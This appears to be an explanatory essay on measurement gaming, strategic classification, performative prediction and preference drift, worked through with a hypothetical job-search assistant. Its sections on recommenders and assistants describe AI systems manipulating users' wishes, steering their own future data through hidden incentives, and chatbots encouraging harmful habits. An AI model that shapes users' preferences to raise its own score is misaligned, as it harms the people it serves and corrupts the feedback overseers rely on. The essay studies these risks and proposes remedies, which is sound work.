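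According to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the government will spend 14 per cent more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than if they were in traditional Medicare, an extra $76 billion. Most of the extra spending comes from favourable selection, which MedPAC (2026) defines as the tendency of people who cost less than their risk score predicts to join these plans. This can happen even if insurers record every diagnosis correctly. In the breakdown reported by Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, favourable selection adds 11 percentage points and more intensive diagnosis coding adds 4, which would be roughly $22 billion. Without these two effects, payments would be 99 per cent of the traditional level.

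The coding figure is in dispute. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* reports that insurers also object that MedPAC ignores the programme's value to its members. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* defends the commission's estimate. The size of the coding effect is uncertain, but both sides' figures show more coding in these plans. The extra diagnoses may be accurate, since an insurer that looks harder will find illnesses that other doctors did not record. Even so, a model trained on both sets of records would tend to rate the insurer's members as sicker than equally ill people in traditional Medicare.

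Job-training officials also tried comparing each person's earnings before and after the course. But people often enrol just after losing a job or taking a pay cut, so their earnings would probably have recovered anyway, and even a useless course can look good by this measure. Officials also tried giving centres more credit for enrolling people from particular groups. Courty, Kim and Marschke, in *Curbing Creamskimming*, found that case workers did enrol more people from those groups, and that the additional people performed less well. Such incentives reduced cream-skimming between groups, but centres could still favour the strongest candidates within each group.

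### Setting a rule that people will respond to

In 2016 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues described this kind of behaviour as a mathematical problem called strategic classification. A designer wants a rule that still sorts people correctly after they have changed their data to get a better result from it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the work that followed.

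Suppose the job-search company recommends applicants to hospitals on the basis of a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Those who would score 60 or more with honest answers are suited to nursing. A recommendation is worth 1 to any applicant, and each extra point costs 0.05 in time spent on coaching. The game then has four steps:

1. The company announces that it will recommend everyone who scores at least t.
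2. Each applicant learns the rule and knows their own honest score, x.
3. An applicant below t pays for coaching if the cost, 0.05(t − x), is no more than 1, which means that x is at least t − 20.
4. The company sees the new score, but not x, and applies its rule.

If the company sets the threshold t at 60, everyone with an honest score of 40 or more gets a recommendation, including many who are unsuited to the work. If it sets t at 80, only those with honest scores of 60 or more find coaching worthwhile, so the company recommends exactly the right people. It has to set the threshold 20 points above the honest score it wants because it expects everyone to inflate their score.

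Hardt and colleagues showed that a designer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change equals a cost attached to the new data minus one attached to the old. The coaching example fits this form. They also proved that no such general guarantee is possible when costs can take any form.

The solution is hard on honest people, because a suitable applicant with a score of 65 now has to buy 15 points of coaching or go without a recommendation. The rule also works only if everyone pays the same price for coaching. If some applicants can get it at half price, they can afford 40 points, and those with honest scores as low as 40 will pass a bar of 80. Raising the bar to 100 would keep them out but would also exclude suitable applicants who pay full price and have honest scores below 80, so no single bar is right for both groups. Podimata notes two other common assumptions that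 rarely hold in practice: that people know exactly how the rule works, and that the designer knows what it costs them to respond.

### Gaming or improvement

The coaching example also assumes that raising a score never makes anyone a better nurse. Suppose instead that applicants raise their scores by taking a course in patient care, at the same cost per point, and that the course prepares them for the job. The company should then set the bar at 60. Applicants with scores between 40 and 59 will study until they reach it, and they will then be suited to nursing. A bar of 80 would discourage all of them from studying.

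The company can't tell from the scores which situation it is in, because many applicants end up exactly at the bar either way. Podimata describes the distinction in terms of causal features, which change a person's real qualifications when changed, and proxy features, which don't. Studying for an exam can make someone a better student, whereas opening more credit cards may raise a credit score without making the person more likely to repay a loan.

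Past data often cannot show whether rewarding a behaviour will lead to real improvement or to gaming. For example, people who have volunteered on a hospital ward may tend to stay longer in nursing jobs. If volunteering teaches them what the work is like, rewarding it will produce nurses who stay. But if people who already love nursing are the ones who volunteer, rewarding it will attract volunteers who want a better score. The same records fit both explanations, and a model can use volunteering to predict who will stay equally well in either case. A randomised trial of volunteering places could show which explanation is right. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in 2020 that any method of designing rules to encourage improvement must solve a causal problem of this kind.

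Officials can easily guess wrong about causes. Until 1990 the Department of Labor also scored training centres on how much they spent for each trainee who got a job. It dropped this measure because it believed the measure discouraged long courses. Centres then offered more classroom training, but a later study by Marschke, included in a review by Heckman and colleagues, found that trainees' earnings gains fell. Classroom training was among the most expensive kinds and raised earnings the least, so the measure had been leading centres to choose better training.

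Good causal evidence is also slow and expensive to get. A randomised trial of the training programme covered only 16 centres, took seven years and cost more than $21 million by one estimate. Courty and Marschke see a trade-off between prompt and accurate measures, because a manager who has to decide what to do next month can't wait seven years.

### Users who steer a recommender

Publishers adapt to ranking systems, and users can also change what a system learns, for instance by liking a video so that they will see more of the same kind. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what other people see. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to boost books by authors from marginalised groups.

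Fedorova and colleagues model a system that learns a few broad patterns of taste from everyone's ratings and ignores weaker ones. Suppose 100 users each give a popular book a rating of 1, 9 other users each give a niche book a rating of 1, and all other ratings are 0. In this simple case, the strength of a pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the number of users who share it. The popular pattern has a strength of 10 and the niche one has a strength of 3. A system that ignores anything below 4 never learns the niche pattern, so it recommends the popular book to those nine users as well.

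Now suppose 20 of the popular book's fans agree to rate the niche book too. If they all give it 0.5, the strength of the second pattern rises to about 3.6 and the recommendations don't change. If they give it 0.8, the strength rises to about 4.3 and the nine get the right book. The 20 still get the popular book, because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche book above 1, the system would have misclassified them as niche readers. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a group can improve recommendations this way when the minority's tastes differ enough from the majority's and the boost is neither too small nor too large.

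They also simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They changed the reading histories of 80 per cent of the users who mostly liked popular books, then trained a language model on the altered data. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed. The experiment shows that such a campaign could work, but nobody has measured the effect of a real one this way, and persuading 80 per cent of mainstream readers to join would be difficult.

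The 20 fans gave ratings that did not match their own tastes, but this was not gaming if the platform's goal is to recommend books that people like, because the ratings served that goal. The platform may even profit, because its users rate more books and so spend more time where it can sell advertising. But a group could exploit the same weakness to bury a book with false bad reviews, and the system could not distinguish helpful campaigns from harmful ones by the ratings alone.

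### Audits and hidden measures

Audits can deter people from falsifying records. If a false record is worth $1,000 to a clinic and the fine for it is $20,000, checking more than one record in 20 makes cheating unprofitable on average. But if auditors wrongly fault one in 50 of the honest records they check, an honest clinic can expect to pay $20 in fines for every record it submits at that rate of checking, and some clinics may decide not to take part. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar problem in a model of organisations that train a shared AI system without pooling their data. Weak penalties leave gaming profitable, while penalties that are too strong also discourage useful cooperation. Audits also miss gaming that leaves the records true, as it did at the training centres.

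Bevan and Hood suggest keeping some uncertainty about what inspectors will check and when, and publishing the details afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, because drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. They also recommend in-person visits, partly because staff often tip off inspectors about problems that don't appear in the statistics. Visits cost more than collecting data, and a manager judged on an undisclosed measure can reasonably complain that nobody said what was wanted.

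Secrecy can also remove the incentive to improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reviews research on surgical report cards and concludes that the report cards seem to improve quality only when they are public, which is also when they lead surgeons to select their patients. Likewise, if the job-search company hid how it scored its questionnaire, applicants would find it harder to buy the right coaching, but they would also not know which course to take.

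Changing the measure regularly gives people less time to learn its weaknesses. The Department of Labor changed the measures for its training centres, but only after discovering each problem, and the first major revision of the JTPA measures took until 1990. Each new measure also makes records harder to compare with earlier ones. A developer who trained a model on records from before and after 1990 would combine two different labels, one for having a job on a day the centre had chosen and one for working during the three months that followed.

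## When the system changes the outcome or the person it is scored on

The American training centres changed their recorded results by choosing when to close a case, but a forecast can change the result itself, even when everyone records it honestly. Many public employment offices forecast which new job seekers will stay unemployed for a long time, and give scarce training places to those most at risk. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performative Learning Theory* that if the training works, those people find work sooner than forecast. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe the opposite case in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, where doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die. The patient then dies, and the forecast counts as correct.

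### Stable and optimal predictions

Developers usually assume that their data come from a fixed source, and look for the model with the smallest average error on data from that source. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that change the outcomes they are about, so it lets the data depend on the model in use. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that appear after its release. A model is at a stable point if no other model would have a lower average error on those same data, so retraining on them returns the same model. It is at an optimal point if no other model has a lower performative risk.

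The two can differ, as a coin-tossing example of theirs shows. In a job-search version with invented numbers, the company forecasts each user's chance p of being in work on day 90 and sends more vacancies to users with higher forecasts. Half the users have recent work experience. The real chances are

with experience: 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.5)

without experience: 0.4 + 0.3(p − 0.5)

| Forecasts | With experience: forecast, real chance | Without experience: forecast, real chance | Brier score |
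|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 50%, 60% | 50%, 40% | 0.250 |
| Stable point | 64.3%, 64.3% | 35.7%, 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Optimal point | 75%, 67.5% | 25%, 32.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal point has a better Brier score than the stable point, even though every forecast is off by 7.5 percentage points at the optimal point and every forecast is right at the stable point. The score is better because extreme forecasts push people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. This harms users without experience, whose chance of work falls from 40 per cent to 32.5 per cent.

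Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey of the field, separate two ways of lowering the error:

new model's error on its own data = its error on current data + the change in that error when the data shift

Reducing the first term is learning, and reducing the second is steering. If the company moves from the stable point to the optimal one, the error on current data rises from 0.230 to 0.241, so the new forecasts look worse. The shift in the data then lowers the error by 0.016. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never count against the model. A company that only retrained on its own data would stay at the stable point, but one that released fifty versions and kept the version that scored best on its own users could reach the optimal point without anyone intending to steer.

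Accurate forecasts are not necessarily useful, either. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that developers can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, overall and within many groups, even when a tiny change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. But Perdomo shows that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk.

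Suppose the company fully helps everyone whose forecast chance of finding work is above 50 per cent, and they all find work. It ignores everyone below 50 per cent, and none of them find work. At exactly 50 per cent, it tosses a coin to decide whether to help. Forecasting 50 per cent for everyone is then accurate on average but doesn't show who will find work. Forecasting 0 for everyone is perfectly accurate, because the company then helps nobody and nobody finds work.

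### What retraining settles on

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the influence is strong. One example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the videos with the highest predictions the best positions, which makes people watch them longer. The average watch time is

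αf* + βf

where f is the current prediction and f* is the stable signal, a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. The weights α and β say how much each matters. Each round, the platform fits a new model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of δf², which favours small predictions. The best new prediction is

new f = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

Setting the new prediction equal to the old one gives the fixed point:

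f = αf* / (1 + δ − β)

Retraining approaches this point only if the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ. The table uses α = 0.2 and a video whose quality is worth 10 minutes.

| β | δ | Fixed point | Prediction there | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2f* | 20 minutes | Closes a tenth of the gap each round |
| 1.2 | 0 | −f* | −10 minutes | Moves away from the fixed point |
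| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.67f* | 6.7 minutes | Closes a fifth of the gap each round |

With β = 0.9, the prediction is twice the video's quality, and it is correct because the prominent position doubles the watch time. With β = 1.2 and no penalty, the formula still gives an answer, but retraining never reaches it. Starting from 0, the predictions rise to 2, 4.4 and 7.3 minutes, and pass six hours by the twentieth round. The penalty stops this growth but makes the predictions less accurate, since people watch for 10 minutes when the platform predicts 6.7.

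The error matters little to a platform that only needs to rank its videos. All the predictions are the same multiple of quality, so the best video still comes first. Hardt concludes that retraining eventually settles on ranking by quality, even if a click is 90 per cent due to the display ranking and 10 per cent due to quality.

That conclusion needs β to be the same for every video, which is unlikely. Take two videos of quality 1, with α = 0.2 and no penalty. One gains little from a prominent position (β = 0.2), while the other has a thumbnail that people click whenever they see it (β = 0.8). Their scores settle at

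0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25 and 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.0

The second video scores four times as high as the first, although the two are equal in quality. With β = 0.8, even a video of quality 0.3 would score 0.3 and outrank the first. A penalty of δ = 0.5 reduces the ratio from 4 to about 1.9, so the second video still scores higher.

Hardt's analysis covers this case and includes a remedy. The predictions for the second video start at 0 and rise to 0.2, 0.36 and then 0.488. The latest increase, 0.128, is 0.8 times the previous one. The platform can use this ratio to find β and subtract the model's influence. This works only if the influence stays the same from round to round, but it can change as real audiences tire of thumbnails.

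Even a perfect estimate of the stable signal may not measure the goal. A 13-week warehouse contract runs past day 90 whatever the assistant predicts, so it contributes to the stable signal in the job-search company's label. Retraining would pick out such contracts as reliably as it picks out good jobs.

### When the user's wishes change

An assistant can also change what its user wants, and so change the standard that the user judges it by. The chatbots that learned to encourage harmful habits in susceptible users did something close to this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

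Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can score well under one and badly under another. The system's actions can also change the person's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a task normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

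In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original wishes score this at −100 per step, and his new wishes score it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. If the system scores each step by the wishes Bob has at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories earn

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so it converts him. That seems clearly wrong. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the job-search assistant encourages a user to try nursing, and the user dreads the idea at first but comes to love the work. The numbers can be identical, so any rule that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules.

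| How the rule scores each step | What the system does over three steps |
|---|---|
| By the person's wishes at the time | Influences |
| By the person's wishes at the end | Influences |
| By the person's wishes at the start | Nothing |
| By the wishes the person would have had without the system | Nothing |
| By wishes at the time, but with a ban on changing them | Nothing |
| By wishes at the time, looking only one step ahead | Nothing |
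| By one set of wishes that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| By every possible set of wishes, all of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Nothing |

Any rule that leads the system to encourage the future nurse also leads it to convert Bob. The designers could choose different wishes in the two cases, but then they would be deciding for themselves which influence is good.

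The cautious rules can also cause harm. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, scoring it by his initial wishes makes it keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. Scoring by his initial wishes makes the system push him into poetry and keep him there.

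A system that looks only one step ahead favours clickbait, which pleases a reader now and erodes trust later. Looking further ahead would avoid the clickbait but can make it worthwhile for the system to influence the reader in other ways. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of tasks in which a person's wishes can change from one set to another but not back. If the system can give a person with the new wishes a higher average reward than one with the old, and it plans far enough ahead, it will always bring about the change.

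These examples show that each rule can fail, but they don't show that it often will. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason for cautious optimism about AI assistants, and they want acceptable trade-offs rather than a perfect rule.

A more specific objection is that the model leaves out whether a person wants to be changed. Bob might object to being converted, while the other user might welcome a push. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly express people's wishes about how their wishes should change. The job-search company could ask users at the start, for example, whether the assistant may suggest other careers. That would settle some cases, but the answers would depend partly on how the question was worded. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive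 Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct a preference while answering, and that they rate the same medical treatment differently when a doctor describes survival rates instead of death rates. They want developers to govern how AI systems change people's preferences over time, and to favour changes that people endorse on reflection. Someone must still decide when a user has reflected enough, and whether the assistant shaped that reflection too.

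### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that rewarding only immediate results can fail to prevent long-term influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data. For example, a recommender can score better by predicting its users' clicks more accurately, or by making its users more predictable. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the training method would not teach that behaviour, and revealed if it would.

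They tested this with a small game in which a learner plays repeatedly against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the training rewarded only the current round, so a learner that worked as intended would defect. Cooperation in this game stands for the undesirable behavior of sacrificing present performance to alter future conditions.

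Ordinary training nearly always produced defection. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. No learner received a reward for planning ahead, but those that had cooperated earlier now had better conditions, so the procedure copied them. Q-learning, another common algorithm, failed without any copying in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last move, it was often cooperating when the benefit of its earlier cooperation arrived.

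The job-search company would do something similar if it trained fifty versions of the assistant on users' immediate reactions and copied the best performers every month. A version that had made its users easier to please during the month would be more likely to be copied.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and users who liked their recommendations came back more often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The additional change appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker systems may pass a test that stronger ones would fail. The researchers built the effect on users into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can amplify such an effect but doesn't measure its size on real platforms.

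To remedy this, they rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's influence would go to the next one. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in the recommender.

### Comparing users with people who got no help

A company can find out how much its system changes outcomes by withholding it from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout. Suppose 1,000 users get the job-search assistant and 1,000 don't. If 60 per cent of the first group and 52 per cent of the second are in work on day 90, the assistant's estimated effect is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

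Scoring by effect instead of outcome can change who gets help. Suppose the company also has a few hours of human coaching to allocate:

| Users | In work with coaching | In work without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recent experience | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Without recent experience | 45% | 30% | 15 points |

If a system is scored on how many coached users find work, it will send the coaches to experienced people. Scoring it on how much coaching improves users' chances of finding work will lead it to send the coaches to less experienced people, whom they help far more. This removes the reward for cream-skimming and for forecasts that come true only because the company neglected the people it expected to fail.

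A holdout does much less about a bad label, because it shows whether the assistant caused a result but not whether the result was worthwhile. If two versions of the assistant place 60 and 63 per cent of similar users, subtracting the holdout's 52 per cent from both leaves the same version ahead. If that version relies on 13-week contracts that the holdout users never heard of, those contracts count as part of its effect.

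The company could also use the holdout to check whether the assistant influences users' wishes. If everyone began by asking for nursing work, and 70 per cent of the holdout but only 50 per cent of the assistant's users still want it on day 90, the assistant has lowered the share who want nursing by about 20 points. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly, as any difference from how a person's wishes would have developed if the system had done nothing. The company could not tell from this figure whether the assistant had worn those users down or had told them honestly about night shifts.

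The main harm is to the people in the holdout. If the assistant's effect is 8 points, about 80 of the 1,000 people left out will be without a job they would otherwise have had. A smaller holdout would harm fewer people but give a less certain estimate. The two groups may also compete for the same vacancies, in which case some of the apparent benefit is jobs that people in the holdout would have got. Since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant, a holdout gives only group averages, which are weak evidence about any single conversation.

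Rodemann and colleagues find a related trade-off in German employment records. The more people a job centre sends to training based on its forecasts, the weaker the guarantee the researchers can prove about the model's accuracy for the wider population. The guarantee covers the worst case, so actual forecasts may be more accurate than it implies, but a job centre that helps everyone it can will still find it harder to learn who needed the help.

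### Ignoring influence through the user's wishes

Another approach leaves the system free to affect people but gives it no credit for results it gets by changing their wishes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this to what they call delicate parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are one example. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part:

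score = the reward the action would earn if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so an agent using it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes that have already happened.

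Now suppose the job-search label is 1 if, on day 90, a user has a job they say they want. Helping would-be nurses apply to hospitals works for half of them, so the average score is 0.50. The assistant could instead talk them into wanting warehouse work. If 80 per cent get a warehouse contract and 90 per cent of those come to want the job, the average score is 0.72. If users' wishes are held fixed at nursing, the warehouse plan scores 0, so the assistant helps with hospital applications.

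Fixing wishes at their starting point ignores the fact that people change their minds anyway. The company could use its holdout to estimate the default. If 70 per cent of the holdout still want nursing on day 90 and 10 per cent have come to want warehouse work, the scores are

hospital applications: 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

warehouse contracts: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The assistant still chooses hospital applications. Its recorded success rate is 50 per cent instead of 72, which a company that advertises the figure may be reluctant to accept. The assistant also gets no credit for helpful influence. If it tells a user about radiography, and the user trains as a radiographer and loves it, the user counts as someone who wanted to be a nurse and failed.

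The calculation is also hard to do properly. The company would need a causal model of how its advice affects users' wishes and how those wishes affect their job search. It cannot learn all of this model from experiments, because no experiment can give someone three months of advice while their wishes develop as if they had received none. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on simulation or on rough approximations, such as treating wishes as fixed from the start. Someone must also measure wishes and decide which ones the assistant should not shape.

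A system can still influence users after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender and found that they slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. They did not stop it, and some drift occurred even when the system chose topics at random, because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The approach is safe only if side effects that nobody is optimising for are mostly harmless. In the job-search case, a user who sees forty warehouse vacancies and two nursing posts every morning may give up on nursing, even if the assistant is not rewarded for it.

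## How people's declared intent drifts before they act

Suppose five people tell a job-search assistant on day 1 that they want a nursing job they will keep, and all five are working in a warehouse on day 90. The company's records don't distinguish a user who gave up on nursing after seeing warehouse vacancies for three months from one who changed their mind for good reasons.

| User | Reason for the change | What happened |
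|---|---|---|
| Ana | New information | Spent a day on a ward and hated it |
| Ben | Weak will | Put off the application form every evening until the deadline had passed |
| Chloe | A vague or insincere declaration | Said "nursing" because her mother was in the room |
| Dev | An outside obstacle | Applied to six hospitals, but the rent fell due before any of them finished its background checks |
| Ewa | Influence by the system | Saw forty warehouse vacancies and two nursing posts every morning until she gave up |

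The company has the same opening sentence, payroll entry and label for all five people. But Ana is better off out of nursing, while Ben and Dev still want to be nurses. A reminder the night before the deadline might have helped Ben but would have been useless to Dev, who needed a hospital that hires quickly. Chloe needed to be asked a better question on day 1. The assistant caused the change only in Ewa's case, and she may not know it.

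A fuller log would separate some of these cases. It would show how many warehouse vacancies Ewa saw, and Dev's applications if he made them through the assistant. It would not distinguish Ana from Ben, because both stopped applying.

A declaration can also be vague for several reasons. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems for tasks such as writing, coding and design, and asked why users leave details out. A would-be nurse who doesn't mention shift patterns may be happy with any, may want day shifts but have forgotten to say so, or may have no view until they compare two rotas. In the last case, the comparison forms the preference, so whoever picks the rotas influences it.

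Ram and colleagues also use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between desire and intention. A desire is one influence on what a person does, whereas an intention settles what they will do and resists reconsideration. They found that current systems almost never separate tentative preferences from firm commitments. Such systems would therefore store Chloe's remark and Ben's long-held ambition as the same sentence.

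### From intention to behaviour

Psychologists have studied the gap between intention and behaviour for about fifty years. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report an average correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies that asked people what they intended and later recorded what they did. Intentions accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Habit explains some of this link, since people who already run every morning also say they intend to. In studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation was 0.22.

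Experiments are better evidence of cause. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. According to Conner and Norman, the treatments raised intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. The typical treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64 per cent. In a later review of 11 exercise experiments by Rhodes and Dickau, behaviour changed even less relative to intentions. Intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.15.

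Even the 0.36 may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. Webb and Sheeran found 15 other experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Some of the 0.36 probably came about in other ways, for instance because the treatment made people more confident.

Stable intentions predict behaviour much better than unstable ones. In a study by Conner and Godin, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among people with less stable ones. The correlation is also weaker for difficult goals and for people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because these people have less time and money to put into the same goal. If a label compared users' first sentences with their jobs on day 90, an assistant would therefore score lower for serving poor users, because they are less likely to end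 up doing what they said they intended.

People's answers also change without any outside obstacle. In *DRACULA* (2026), a study of AI agents that research and write reports, 18 people chose which actions an agent should take on their own queries, and chose again five months later. The two sets of choices matched with an F1 score of 0.672, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted the original choices about as well (0.664) from each user's history. Some of the mismatch may be inconsistency rather than drift, since people often answer the same question differently even on the same day.

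Weak will is easier to see when people face the same options twice, once for later and once for now. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers. Subscribers ranked the films they wanted to rent, held three at a time and paid no late fees. They chose rentals for some future evening, then decided what to watch on the night itself. The researchers scored each film by how far people felt they should watch it rather than wanted to.

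Milkman and colleagues looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. When the first film was the worthier one, customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when it was not. They also estimated that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. These effects are small, and most customers watched films in the order they had planned. The delay shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests it was a lapse rather than a sensible way to use the service.

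The drift was much larger on HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook. Depending on the difficulty the user picks, it may show a timer, hide the news feed until the user asks for it, or close the tab after a countdown. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) found that "no intervention" was the least popular choice when people installed the extension. Among the 1,240 users who made at least 200 choices, 73 per cent were choosing no intervention by the 200th.

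In another study, 644 HabitLab users could also choose to see the question again on their next visit or after an hour, a day or a week. The most common choice was no intervention now and the question again on the next visit. People who had stopped caring could have postponed the question for a week, so many of these users probably still expected to do better next time. Kovacs and colleagues compare them to a dieter who breaks the diet and promises it is just this once.

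The logs cannot rule out other explanations. Some people may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline that had since passed, or found the interventions more distracting than helpful. Others may have liked being asked, although the question alone did not reduce their time on the sites.

A model trained to predict these choices could have scored very well by guessing that users would repeat their last answer. Kovacs and colleagues calculated that this guess would be right 92.8 per cent of the time if HabitLab asked at most once a week. But acting on it would have left most long-term users without help, including those who still hoped to start using it again.

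### Asking about an intention can change behaviour

Asking users about their intentions more often would give the company more recent declarations, but the questions can change what people do. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of this effect. Asking people about a behaviour increased it by 0.24 standard deviations on average, or 0.15 after a correction for missing studies. In one of the stronger results, 26 per cent of students asked about exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

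The wording of the question seems to matter. Asking people to predict what they would do had an effect of 0.29, while asking what they intended had an effect of 0.12, which was not statistically significant. The effect was larger for easy behaviours, and there was none on average for risky or undesirable ones.

For the job-search company, asking "Do you expect to be working as a nurse in three months?" is therefore a mild treatment as well as a measurement. If the company asks the assistant's users but not the holdout group, it will attribute any effect of the question to the assistant.

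### Which moment's intent to score

To score the assistant on whether users got what they wanted, the company must decide which point in time to judge by. It could use what users first said they wanted, what they later did, or what they endorse in hindsight.

Users make the original declaration before the assistant can influence them, and usually before temptation sets in. Judged against that declaration, Ewa's warehouse job correctly counts as a failure. But so does Ana's new job, although she is glad to have left nursing, and an assistant scored this way would gain by persuading her to go back. The problem grows with time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that people's goals can change a great deal over months of using an AI system, while most training methods for language models assume fixed preferences.

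The argument for using the later act is that taking a job commits a person more than stating an intention does. An act also reflects whatever the user has learned since day 1, so this standard is right for Ana. It is wrong for Dev, because he took the warehouse job to pay the rent. Counting that job as his preference would teach the assistant to offer warehouse work to other people who are short of money. The standard would also reward the assistant for wearing Ewa down.

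In hindsight, users have the advantage of knowing how things turned out. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their conversations with language models, then rated 71 of those conversations again an average of about 44 hours later. Some changed their ratings after running the code or cooking the recipe that a model had suggested. Hindsight can also reveal lapses like Ben's. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), people regretted their social media sessions more at night, when scrolling competes with sleep, even after the researchers accounted for session length.

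But people also revise their judgments for reasons unrelated to results. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) describes a trial of messages that encouraged healthy habits. Participants ranked the messages, learned which method had produced each one, and ranked them again. The average rank of messages from a language model alone worsened from 3.49 to 4.12, while that of messages from a simpler learning algorithm improved from 7.23 to 6.64. These shifts were unrelated to how helpful participants had found the messages during the trial, though they were small compared with the differences between participants.

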